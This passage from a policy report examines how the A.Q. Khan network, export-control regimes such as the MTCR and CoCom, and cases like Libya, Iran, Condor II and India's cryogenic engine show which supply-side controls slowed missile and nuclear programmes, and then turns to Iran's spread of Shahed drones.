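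The Malaysian police concluded that the factory's managers thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The police may have been biased, since the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). But their conclusion is plausible, because Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the parts could not be sure what they were for. Albright and Hinderstein also think many of the network's suppliers did not know what their products were for. Others probably knew, especially Europeans who had dealt with Khan for years.

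### What Libya's money bought

Libya's case shows what a rich buyer with little industry could get from such a network. It is unusually well documented because Libya later opened its programme to inspectors, although Libya's first account omitted a good deal. Libya maintained that its dealings with Khan began in 1995 until members of the network told the IAEA in 2007 about earlier contacts.

After turning Khan down in 1984, Libya made a first deal with him between 1989 and 1991. It received some drawings and components and thought them poor value. A UN embargo in 1992 stranded much of the remaining equipment in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some. Libya came back in 1995 wanting a complete enrichment plant. The CIA believed Khan charged $100 million. When American officials mentioned this figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million, according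 to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

| What Libya wanted | What had arrived by the end of 2003 | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and parts for about 200 more | Ran one successfully by October 2000; completed no cascade |
| 10,000 P-2 centrifuges | Two samples, then many parts but no rotors | Assembled none from the parts |
| Uranium gas (20 tonnes discussed) | About 2 tonnes | Never used it in a centrifuge, by its own account |
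| A workshop to make centrifuge parts | Most of the equipment | Left it in boxes |
| A nuclear weapon design | 95–97% of the drawings | Nothing, by its own account |

Libya took about three years to get a single P-1 centrifuge running, even though 20 had arrived assembled. It began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons.

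The P-2 order was much more ambitious. A plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. But the network never delivered the rotors, the spinning tubes that have to survive extreme speeds. Tahir said the workshop was meant to make the components Libya could not obtain abroad. If those included rotors, the plan left some of the hardest work to Libya, the least experienced partner. The network did offer training, and seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to operate one machine tool.

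The weapon design was for a 1966 Chinese warhead that was too big for Libya's Scud missiles. Albright and Hinderstein considered the drawings precise enough for Libya to have made most of the components. But the IAEA, whose inspectors had visited Libyan military workshops and research institutes, concluded that Libya could not make the components.

Experts also disagree about whether Libya would eventually have got its enrichment plant to work. Albright and Hinderstein thought it could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s, partly because the network had promised continuing technical help. RUSI is more doubtful, noting that much of the equipment was barely unpacked and that some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to replace them. The programme ended before either view could be tested, but Libya's slow progress with the 20 simpler machines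 makes Albright and Hinderstein's estimate look optimistic.

### The seizure of the BBC China

By early 2003 Britain and the United States had informants inside the network and had decided to shut it down. On 4 October the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts from the Malaysian factory, roughly 2.5% of what the P-2 order required.

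The search missed other cargo for the same programme. Investigators found electrical equipment from a Turkish firm still on board only when the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. Tahir also claimed that he got another consignment to Libya two weeks after the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein credit the operation to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop such shipments, but the initiative could stop only the containers its informants knew about.

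The seizure mattered less for the parts Libya lost than for what it proved. RUSI explains that it let London and Washington show Libya and Pakistan how much they knew without giving away their informants. Libya had already approached Britain in March 2003, after years of talks about lifting sanctions and as the invasion of Iraq began, so the seizure did not start its disarmament. But it made the centrifuge programme harder for Libya to hide in the negotiations. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and then gave inspectors documents, equipment and details of its payments to the network.

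Libya's disclosures made it much harder for Pakistan to keep protecting Khan. The CIA's director, George Tenet, had met President Pervez Musharraf in a New York hotel room in 2003 and confronted him with details of Khan's activities, as the journalist Gordon Corera told the Carnegie Council (2006). Pakistan still resisted arresting Khan. Early in 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called Musharraf to warn that Washington would go public within weeks. Khan was soon in custody. In February he confessed on television to selling nuclear technology and received a pardon.

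### Why Iran got further than Libya

Iran bought similar designs from the same network and built an industry with them. Its programme began in 1985. It received drawings of the P-1 and sample parts in 1987, the two containers of used machines in 1994–95, drawings of the P-2 by 1996, and technical advice in 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999.

Iran differed mainly in the work it did between deliveries. It bought machine tools, special metals and about 2,000 components, many of them directly from German and Swiss firms, and suppliers are thought to have trained its staff. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iranian engineers tried until 1997 to get a centrifuge to work, then spent five years assembling and testing machines in a Tehran workshop before moving to a full-sized site at Natanz. International inspectors who visited in 2003 were surprised by how advanced the site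 was. Corera reports that when one inspector asked how Iran had done it, his escort credited information from the internet.

Even so, Iran did not test its first complete cascade, of 164 centrifuges, until April 2006, 19 years after the first drawings arrived, although it had suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure for part of the last three of those years. By 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium.

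Libya began working on centrifuges in the early 1980s, before Iran did, so a late start alone does not explain its failure. A foreign expert helped its technicians until 1992 without producing a working machine. Libya tried to buy a finished plant, while Iran, which was better able to absorb what it bought, used its purchases to learn how to make and improve centrifuges itself.

It is harder to say how much time Khan saved Iran. Albright and Hinderstein argue that his designs let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Montgomery (2005) doubts the value of help without tacit knowledge, and found in *Ringing in Proliferation* that Iran, Libya and North Korea had not significantly shortened their development times. The dates give this finding some support. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium about ten years after Khan's return, while Iran, which had Pakistan's tested design, took almost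 twice as long to run one full cascade. But Iran might have taken even longer without the designs. Other researchers, such as Scott Kemp in his study of centrifuge programmes, question whether a determined state needs a supplier like Khan.

### Proliferation rings

Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba saw the Khan network as part of a larger change. They argued that developing countries were learning to make sensitive goods themselves and could increasingly fill the gaps in their programmes by trading with one another in "proliferation rings". If these rings matured, their members would no longer need suppliers who obeyed the rules, so export controls would become irrelevant. Programmes would also become cheaper and faster, leaving other governments less time to react.

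They described one ring for missiles, centred on North Korea, and one for centrifuges, centred on Pakistan. A barter deal linked the two rings. Pakistan got North Korea's No-dong missiles, and in return Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge designs and parts to North Korea in about 1998. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and American pressure was making China a less reliable source of missiles. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States and wanted another route to a bomb.

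Much of the evidence for these exchanges came from unnamed officials, and some of it remains uncertain. For example, sources disagree about who supplied the uranium gas that Libya received in 2001. RUSI's 2023 article names North Korea, which would make the shipment a good example of a ring at work, but the Malaysian police report says the gas came from Pakistan. The Arms Control Association quoted an IAEA official as saying that the agency had uncorroborated information about North Korea but no proof, and in 2008 the IAEA still could not confirm the source.

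Montgomery countered that these networks looked more like wheels than rings, with a supplier such as Pakistan at the hub and customers who had little to offer one another. The difference matters for policy because a wheel collapses without its hub, while the members of a ring could keep trading after one dropped out.

The network still depended heavily on industrial countries. The IAEA traced equipment for Libya's P-2 order to entities in 13 countries, including Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and Switzerland. North Korea bought aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, but authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt.

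Later events fit Montgomery's view better than Braun and Chyba's, though not entirely. RUSI finds that no comparable network appeared in the 20 years after the BBC China seizure. Iran and North Korea instead used their own agents to buy parts on the international market, as sanctioned buyers of drone parts do today. Braun and Chyba cited a CIA estimate that North Korea could be producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-2000s, in about half the time other developing countries had needed. The first centrifuge plant that North Korea showed to outsiders, in 2010, appeared to have about 2,000 machines, but the country may have had an earlier, secret plant. North Korea also built a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. Braun and Chyba had feared this kind of trade, but it was a deal between two governments and did not need a black market.

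### How much did Pakistan's government know?

Khan said in his confession that he had acted without the approval of any Pakistani government. Many experts doubt this, but he did have unusual freedom. *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) describes how Khan found it difficult to work under anybody and secured his own laboratory, separate from Pakistan's atomic energy commission. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler until 1988, played the two institutions against each other. With his own laboratory and foreign contacts, and a rival institution to outdo, Khan could have done a good deal without asking permission.

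How much Pakistani officials knew about Khan's deals may have differed from one customer to another. They are most likely to have known about the deal with North Korea, since it gave Pakistan a missile that could reach much further into India. Braun and Chyba thought it would be surprising if Khan had made that deal on his own. They found Pakistan's interest in helping Iran much harder to explain. The Libyan sale looks the most commercial, because the network had most of the P-2 centrifuge parts made outside Pakistan. But the older centrifuges came from Pakistan's own stock, and Tahir said Khan had told him that centrifuges and uranium gas were flown from Pakistan to Libya.

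*Nuclear Black Markets*, an IISS study reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concludes that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, and that the balance between the two varied with the circumstances. It argues that Pakistan's leaders should have known what he was doing, though they may have preferred not to ask.

Khan could not have built this business without the Pakistani state behind him, whatever its officials knew about it. Pakistan had paid to develop and test the centrifuges he sold. His position also protected him. When the United States complained, Pakistan usually denied everything, and American officials would not or could not share enough evidence to change its mind. The United States also wanted other things from Pakistan. The Pakistani government worried that moving against Khan would disrupt its own weapons programme, and he was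 a national hero. Even after his arrest, Pakistan did not let foreign investigators interview him, and by 2006 it had prosecuted none of the Pakistanis it had detained.

### What the network could sell, and where it was exposed

The network did best with goods it could copy, take from surplus stock or split into ordinary-looking parts. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, observed that a component could be designed in one country, made in another and shipped through a third, which meant that few of the people involved saw the whole project. The network did worse with goods that few firms could make, as the missing rotors show, and with skills that took years to learn.

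The network's dependence on a few people was a serious weakness. Khan and Tahir knew most of the customers and suppliers, so Tahir's account let investigators trace many of the others. Specialist manufacturing was another weakness. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that investigators identified only about half a dozen key workshops. Making parts for 10,000 centrifuges was also much harder to hide than selling a few used ones. Albright argues in a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* that the network overreached, and that the CIA's penetration of the Malaysian factory led to the seizure of the ship's cargo.

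Some specialist suppliers also had a commercial reason to be careful. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found vacuum equipment from the German company Leybold at Iraq's nuclear sites. Hobbs and Young report that the company then lost major contracts in Japan and the United States. A small workshop that knew nothing about centrifuges had less reason to question a profitable order.

Khan's export business lasted nearly 20 years, from the offer to Libya in 1984 to his arrest in 2004. Western intelligence agencies had watched him since the late 1970s, in 1995 inspectors obtained Iraq's records of his offer, and by the late 1990s the agencies had signs that he was helping Iran and North Korea. Stopping him took so long partly because of gaps in what they knew and partly because it was difficult to make Pakistan act. Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges lasted a much shorter time, about three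 years from the delivery of its two sample P-2s to the seizure at Taranto.

Investigators could close workshops and remove machines from Libya, but they could not be sure of recovering the designs. The IAEA found that much of the network's information on centrifuges and nuclear weapons was in electronic form, and that some of the weapons documents network members held were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Albright and Hinderstein warned that these files could become the core of another network because they were easy to copy and hide.

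## Which supply-side controls slowed missile and nuclear programmes?

Most supply-side controls on missile and nuclear technology are agreements among exporting governments about what their companies may sell. Their record is mixed. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) helped to end a missile that European companies were developing for Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. It also delayed an Indian space rocket, but India, Iran and North Korea still went ahead with long-range missiles. Even where a programme stopped, researchers disagree about how much the controls contributed.

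### How the controls work

The MTCR grew out of talks between the United States and Britain in 1982–83, which Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany soon joined. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) records that the seven began applying the restrictions in 1985, two years before they announced them. The regime now has 35 members. Each promises, without a treaty, to apply the same guidelines and list of goods to its own exports.

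The list has two categories. Category I covers rockets, missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km or more, along with major components such as engines and guidance systems. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting these, and have agreed never to export factories for making them. Category II covers less sensitive parts, materials and equipment, most of them dual-use. Members decide on these case by case and can approve a sale if the buyer guarantees how it will use the goods.

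Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, has said that the 500 kg threshold was based on the weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and the 300 km threshold on the distance that mattered in the smallest regions where a country might use one. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, instead trace the range to the Soviet Scud. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime's first 25 years, adds that the negotiators had already given up on stopping the Scud, which about a dozen countries owned by 1987, and wrote the rules to avoid confronting it. Both explanations are probably right. A Canadian government paper from 1987, which Ozga cites, gave the strategic reason for 300 km but also called it a workable and achievable limit.

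In 1993 the members extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any size if the exporting government believes the buyer intends them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A year later they agreed to consult one another before selling something that another member had refused to sell. But the regime has no inspectors, penalties or permanent staff, and its decisions require consensus. The United States partly makes up for this with a 1990 law that imposes sanctions when companies outside the regime trade in listed goods with other outsiders. It had used the law six times by early 1994.

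The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, does a similar job for nuclear exports. Scheinman (2021) counts the overhaul of its policies and control lists among the major non-proliferation successes of the 1990s. Its members have not always agreed. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked them to stop selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology to any state that did not already have it. The proposal failed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and the Obama administration instead asked individual buyers to give up the technology in return for American nuclear cooperation. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted.

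Any control list leaves gaps, and governments have adopted three other measures to fill them. The United States introduced a catch-all control on unlisted goods in 1990, and the MTCR's members adopted the principle in 2003. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states, including those in no supplier group, to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Since 2003 governments have also helped one another to intercept cargoes under the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose best-known case is the BBC China.

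### The Cold War embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an earlier and more ambitious attempt to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It operated from 1949 to 1994, and its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It too was informal, and its members met regularly in Paris to negotiate the lists of controlled goods and technology.

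It is hard to tell how far CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of its lessons for today's controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort and so was judging his own work. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The study describes the Soviet economy's inefficiency as perhaps the most important factor. The Soviet Union got much Western technology through smuggling, espionage and third countries, but its industries were poor at absorbing it and putting it to wider use.

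Companies in the countries imposing the embargo also broke it. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, much quieter propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines.

CoCom's lists also tended to grow. In the 1970s American officials began to care less about products, such as computers, than about the knowledge needed to design and make them. This made sense, because a country with that knowledge can make its own products. But civilian industry used the same knowledge, so the controls covered more ordinary trade, became harder to enforce, and gave allies more reason to ignore them.

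Washington and Moscow worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies, even as they built up their own arsenals. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) finds that these efforts were weaker than some people wanted but steadier and more successful than CoCom's embargo on conventional technology. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear states, whereas CoCom's members often wanted to sell technology that Washington wanted to withhold.

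### Condor II

Argentina began developing missiles in 1979 with help from Western Europe. It hired the West German firm MBB, through a Swiss group of companies called Consen, to work on the Condor I, which was meant to carry 400 kg for 150 km. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains that the Falklands War of 1982 raised Argentina's ambitions. France imposed an arms embargo early in the war, which left Argentina with only five Exocet anti-ship missiles, and its air force was not prepared to fight so far out to sea. After the war, the air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The Condor II was supposed to carry 500 kg for 1,000 km.

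Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion. Egypt acted as a middleman and used its good relations with Washington, while Argentina hosted the programme and brought in its European contacts. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms took part. MBB worked on guidance and on integrating the parts, while SNIA-BPD of Italy supplied motors, Sagem of France guidance and control systems, and MAN of West Germany mobile launchers.

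Those three countries were founding members of the MTCR, so from 1987 Washington could hold them to the commitments they had just made. That autumn, American and British officials complained that SNIA-BPD was still supplying the project. According to Ozga, the United States blocked American technology sales to the company until Italy dealt with the complaint the following April. In July 1989, Italian authorities charged nine former SNIA-BPD employees with illegally exporting missile technology to Argentina.

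American investigators also targeted Egypt's part in the project. In 1988 they charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials. He later pleaded guilty to exporting about 200 kg of a carbon composite used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. The historian Owen Sirrs, cited by NTI, concludes that the indictment of Helmy and his associates broke up the procurement network.

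The money ran out at about the same time. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, when its finances were weak after the war with Iran. By one estimate, finishing the missile without partners would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. By then, Argentina's inflation had reached 40% a month and its government was behind on its foreign debt.

Carlos Menem ended the programme after becoming president in 1989. Civilian rule alone had not ended it. His predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín, who won the 1983 election after the military junta's defeat in the Falklands, had kept the Condor II going, partly because it attracted European technology and foreign cash. It attracted much less of both by the time Menem took office. In September 1989, American officials told Menem that Argentina could lose credits and funding if it continued the programme. The air force and many senior officials opposed giving in, but a year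 later Menem told President George H. W. Bush that the programme was inactive. In 1993 Argentina decided to tear down the factory and joined the MTCR. The United States agreed to sell it advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems.

Export controls came too late to stop Argentina from finishing the Condor II factory by 1986 or building five prototypes by 1990. But the missile never made a full test flight, and its guidance still had major problems when the programme ended. European firms had supplied much of the guidance technology, so losing their help probably hurt, although guidance is difficult even with willing suppliers. The controls slowed the programme and raised its cost just as Argentina lost its partners' money and elected a president who wanted good relations with Washington. If Iraq had kept paying, the same controls might only have delayed the missile.

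### India's rocket engine

India was paying for its own programme and did not intend to give it up. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space programme, for cryogenic engines and the know-how to make them. The contract was worth 2.35 billion rupees, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. India needed the engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to launch heavy communications satellites.

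S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO's headquarters, thought the deal for Soviet cryogenic engines clearly violated the MTCR and that Moscow was too weak to resist American pressure. Nobody at ISRO would listen, he later recalled in an interview quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). In May 1992 the United States announced that all MTCR members considered the sale inconsistent with the guidelines, according to a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States banned trade with ISRO and its Russian supplier for two years. In 1993 Russia backed out of transferring the technology. India received seven finished engine stages instead of five plus the technology to build more, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project*.

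An engine made in India first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India (2014). ISRO's scientists say that it took them 20 years because other countries denied them the technology. Russian help would almost certainly have saved time, but nobody can say whether it would have saved five years or 15. In 1992 Frontline quoted a forecast that India would need eight years without foreign help, compared with the 15 years that advanced countries had taken. Because the forecast already assumed no foreign help, missing it by more than a decade mainly shows that it was too optimistic. The project also suffered a major setback at home when Nambi Narayanan, a senior propulsion engineer, was falsely accused of spying.

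The delay mostly affected India's civilian space programme. The Wire, an Indian news site, points out that fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days, which makes it a poor choice for a missile that may have to launch at short notice. Ghoshal notes in *India's GSLV Mark III* that India's long-range missiles were already advancing with solid fuel. By 2018 India had tested one with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 km. India joined the MTCR in 2016 without giving up any of its missiles.

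The embargo may even have strengthened the case for building missiles domestically. In *Looking Back*, a critical history of the regime in Arms Control Today, the security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu quotes an official justification for India's missile programme that included reducing the country's vulnerability to foreign embargoes. Sidhu also points to Indian and Israeli missile tests between 1987 and 1989, but these are weaker evidence because missiles tested within two years of the regime's founding must have been in development before it.

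### Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea had far fewer ties to the West to lose than Argentina did, and they could help each other. Spector, who views the MTCR favourably overall, accepts that their missiles improved steadily, partly through secret cooperation that the controls largely could not reach. The UN Security Council eventually imposed much stricter rules than the MTCR's. It turned the MTCR's list of goods into an embargo on North Korea and required Council approval for any sale of those goods to Iran.

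Missile technology still got through the controls. Karp cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. That year North Korea also displayed a missile that appeared to derive from a Soviet submarine-launched design. Russia had been a member of the MTCR since 1995, so its government had either broken the rules or failed to enforce them.

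The controls may have slowed both countries without stopping either. In 2011 a UN panel noted conflicting views on how sanctions were affecting Iran's missile programme. In 2012 the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin argued that export controls could no longer stop Iran's missile industry, and that imports mainly helped it move faster. If he was right, blocking a shipment could still delay the programme.

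### How much credit does the MTCR deserve?

Spector bases his favourable judgement on how few countries have dangerous missiles. In 2018 he counted ten states with both powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction: the nine nuclear powers and Syria. Most countries had neither. Karp notes that about a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but by 2012 only Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan were candidates. Along with the Condor II, Spector lists Brazil's cancellation of two missile programmes, decisions by Taiwan and South Africa to abandon space rockets that could have become missiles, and the destruction of Soviet-made missiles in Eastern Europe.

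Sceptics accept most of these events but explain them differently. Sidhu argues in *Looking Back* that Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa changed course at least as much because of domestic politics and safer regions. Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Alberque and Wright conclude that a state willing to pay for advanced missiles is likely to get them unless the regime's members add other rewards or punishments. Mistry, in *Beyond the MTCR*, thinks the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles.

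Spector and the sceptics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He says that outside events helped in virtually all of his cases, and that the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press when an opportunity came. The sceptics agree that controls rarely stopped anyone without diplomacy. The two sides still disagree about whether the diplomacy would have worked as well without the controls. In the case of the Condor II, it probably would not have. Washington had tried to get European firms out of such projects before 1987, but it was in a stronger position once their governments had signed up to common rules.

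Several causes usually acted at once, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Argentina faced an investigation, a debt crisis, the loss of its partners and American threats within about two years, and no comparable country faced only some of these.

Programmes that were deterred by export controls are even harder to study. A government that drops a missile project because nobody will sell it the engines leaves no factory or test flight, and perhaps no document. Licence records help only a little. In the MTCR's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 export licences and the other members reported 13 refusals, according to Ozga. The small numbers could mean that the rules had little effect, or that companies did not apply for licences they knew their governments would refuse.

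This uncertainty can make controls look more or less effective than they are. Supporters can credit them with every missile that nobody built. But success makes the regime look worse over time, because the countries easiest to persuade give up their programmes and only the most determined remain. In 2012 Karp observed that people had begun to judge the MTCR almost entirely by Iran and North Korea, the two cases where it had the least influence.

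### Why did cruise missiles spread further?

The MTCR did much worse with cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. According to Alberque and Wright, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them in 1987, but 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021. They give no source for the count, and it must leave out anti-ship missiles, since Argentina was already firing Exocets in 1982. The count also doesn't show how many of the new owners broke any rule, because members could sell to one another and many cruise missiles are too small or short-ranged for Category I. Even so, cruise missiles spread while the list of ballistic missile programmes shrank.

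Spector shows that the Missile Technology Control Regime's 1987 guidelines already covered cruise missiles and drones, so missing rules do not explain any failure to control them. Ozga's account of the original list supports Spector, although Alberque and Wright say that members added both in 1992.

The technology explains part of the difference. A large ballistic missile needs big rocket motors, whose main civilian use is launching satellites, so few companies make them and an order attracts attention. A cruise missile has much more in common with ordinary aircraft, including its engine and airframe. Cruise missile technology also became simpler, and more countries learned to make small jet engines and precise guidance systems. Sidhu thinks the regime's founders wrongly assumed cruise missiles would be too sophisticated for new producers.

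The regime's leading members also wanted cruise missiles for themselves, and exporting them was profitable. They used these missiles in one war after another from 1991, which made it difficult to argue that nobody else should have them. In 2002, governments agreed a code of conduct against missile proliferation that excluded cruise missiles. South Korea and Taiwan gave up ballistic missile projects under American pressure, then developed advanced cruise missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further than most critics and argues that the United States should deliberately spread missiles and drones to chosen partners.

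One-way attack drones resemble cruise missiles in most of these respects, and their parts are cheaper and easier to find.

### Can controls still stop a centrifuge programme?

Nuclear controls have depended heavily on keeping enrichment technology scarce. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions whether that is still possible. He examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and formerly secret British and American government studies. He concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any imports that export controls could cover.

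Kemp's team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools became more than adequate for making centrifuges. Fourteen countries had developed centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to a summary of the study by Nextgov (2014).

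Running a research and development programme remains difficult. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, which fits Libya's failure to use most of what it bought from Khan. He accepts that controls can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run laboratory may stop work when it cannot buy a part that a well-run one would find a way to make.

If Kemp is right, export controls can no longer prevent a competent and patient government from enriching uranium. But Kroenig's results suggest that foreign help can still speed up a programme, and a government that has built a basic centrifuge still needs much more work to complete a cascade, which took Iran 19 years.

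Most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb. Kemp thinks such states value their economic and security ties more than a weapon they do not need, and he wants policy to focus on the threats and the desire for status that make others want one. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite also attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to politics, particularly a climate that the United States created to encourage restraint.

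### What is delay worth?

If controls can only delay a determined state, their value depends on what happens during the delay. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply-side controls work largely through secondary effects. They may not permanently prevent a state from acquiring a technology, but they delay its programme and frustrate the people running it.

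Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), helps to explain why this could matter. Drawing on nine states, it argues that even a determined government doesn't follow a straight path to the bomb, because its leaders repeatedly decide whether to speed up, slow down or end the programme, and international conditions affect those decisions. A slow programme has to survive more of these decisions, along with more changes of government, budget crises and chances for a foreign power to offer a deal. The Condor II outlasted the junta that started it and the president who followed, but ended under the next president. Libya had been pursuing centrifuges for about 20 years when it decided that better relations with the West were worth more.

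Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, makes a similar argument in New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education*. He compares proliferation to illness and death, which are worth postponing even if nobody can prevent them, and adds that delay gives other policies time to work.

Delay also gave North Korea and Iran time to train engineers and build factories, which left them less exposed to the next embargo. Koch's argument therefore applies best to programmes with doubtful political support or a weak technical base. If a country's leaders all want the weapon, a ten-year delay may only postpone it while the country builds an industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

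### The conditions behind the successes

The successful cases shared four conditions: few suppliers, a chokepoint visible to outsiders, agreement among the suppliers, and pressure to reduce the buyer's demand for the weapon. The table compares five cases, and its entries are judgements.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Visible chokepoint? | Did suppliers agree? | Pressure on demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
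| Condor II | Yes, mainly West European firms | Yes, motors and guidance | Mostly, from 1987 | Strong | Stopped |
| India's cryogenic engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, once Russia gave way | Weak | Engine delayed, missiles continued |
| Iranian and North Korean missiles | Yes, but some outside the regime | Partly | No | Sanctions, with few rewards | Continued, perhaps more slowly |
| Cruise missiles | No, and numbers grew | Rarely | On paper | Little | Spread widely |
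| Basic centrifuges | Often not needed | No | Increasingly | Strong for most states | Many states able, few built bombs |

Having few suppliers helps only if they agree to restrict sales. In July 1989 the United States protested when France planned to sell rocket-engine technology to Brazil. Ozga records that France seemed to withdraw, then began to reconsider after China approached Brazil. A supplier that follows the rules risks losing the contract to one that does not, so an agreement is harder to maintain when a sale is more valuable.

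Pressure to reduce countries' demand for missiles usually included rewards. Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 after winning access to American help for its space rockets, and South Korea joined in 2001 after securing permission to build missiles within the regime's limits. Karp defends these bargains, which purists saw as concessions, on the grounds that few countries would have joined without them. The bargains also gave new members something to lose if they broke the rules.

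The difference between Argentina and India suggests that the four conditions have different effects. Both countries depended on a few foreign suppliers for technology they could not yet make, and Washington persuaded those suppliers to stop providing it. Argentina gave up its missile because it could no longer afford it and wanted what the United States was offering. India still wanted its rocket as much as before, so it spent 20 years learning to build the engine.

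## How are state patrons spreading drones and autonomous targeting today?

The Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone has spread from patron to client much as the Soviet Scud missile did, but faster. Iran supplied it or closely related models to armed groups in Yemen, Lebanon and Iraq, and sold it to Russia in 2022. Russia now makes an improved version, and Western officials say it has sent drones back to Iran.

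Investigators have documented some of these transfers by examining wreckage or seized shipments. Governments assert others without publishing their evidence, and a few are only inferred from timing or appearance. A client can own thousands of these drones without having autonomous targeting, because most of them fly to fixed coordinates or follow a pilot's commands.

### Iran's design and its first clients

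The standard model, the Shahed-136, is a triangular, propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead of roughly 50 kg. The launch crew enters the target's coordinates beforehand, and the drone navigates there using satellite signals and motion sensors. The basic version has no camera, so it can hit a building but not a lorry that has moved.

Triangular drones first drew wide attention in 2019. That September, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed an attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant. UN experts doubted that the Houthis had launched it, and Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied it. The experts found that the Houthis had a new triangular drone and that some of their new weapons had technical features similar to Iranian ones. They did not say whether Iran had delivered the weapons directly, according to Levant News' *Yemen’s Houthi militia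 in possession of new arms*.

Iran was supplying drones to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, by 2004, when Hezbollah flew one over northern Israel. Israel recovered the wreckage of others during the 2006 war. Israeli officials say that Hezbollah also captured Israeli Spike anti-tank missiles in that war and passed them to Iran, which copied the design and supplied the copy, the Almas, to Hezbollah. The Almas uses a camera to home in on its target, which is a form of terminal guidance.

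The evidence linking Iran to Iraqi militias' drones comes from the wreckage of one drone. That drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, and the US government blamed militias based in Iraq. American prosecutors later said that the FBI had traced its navigation unit to a company in Tehran. The unit helped the drone reach a fixed point, and nothing in the charges suggested that it could choose a target.

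### How Iran arms the Houthis

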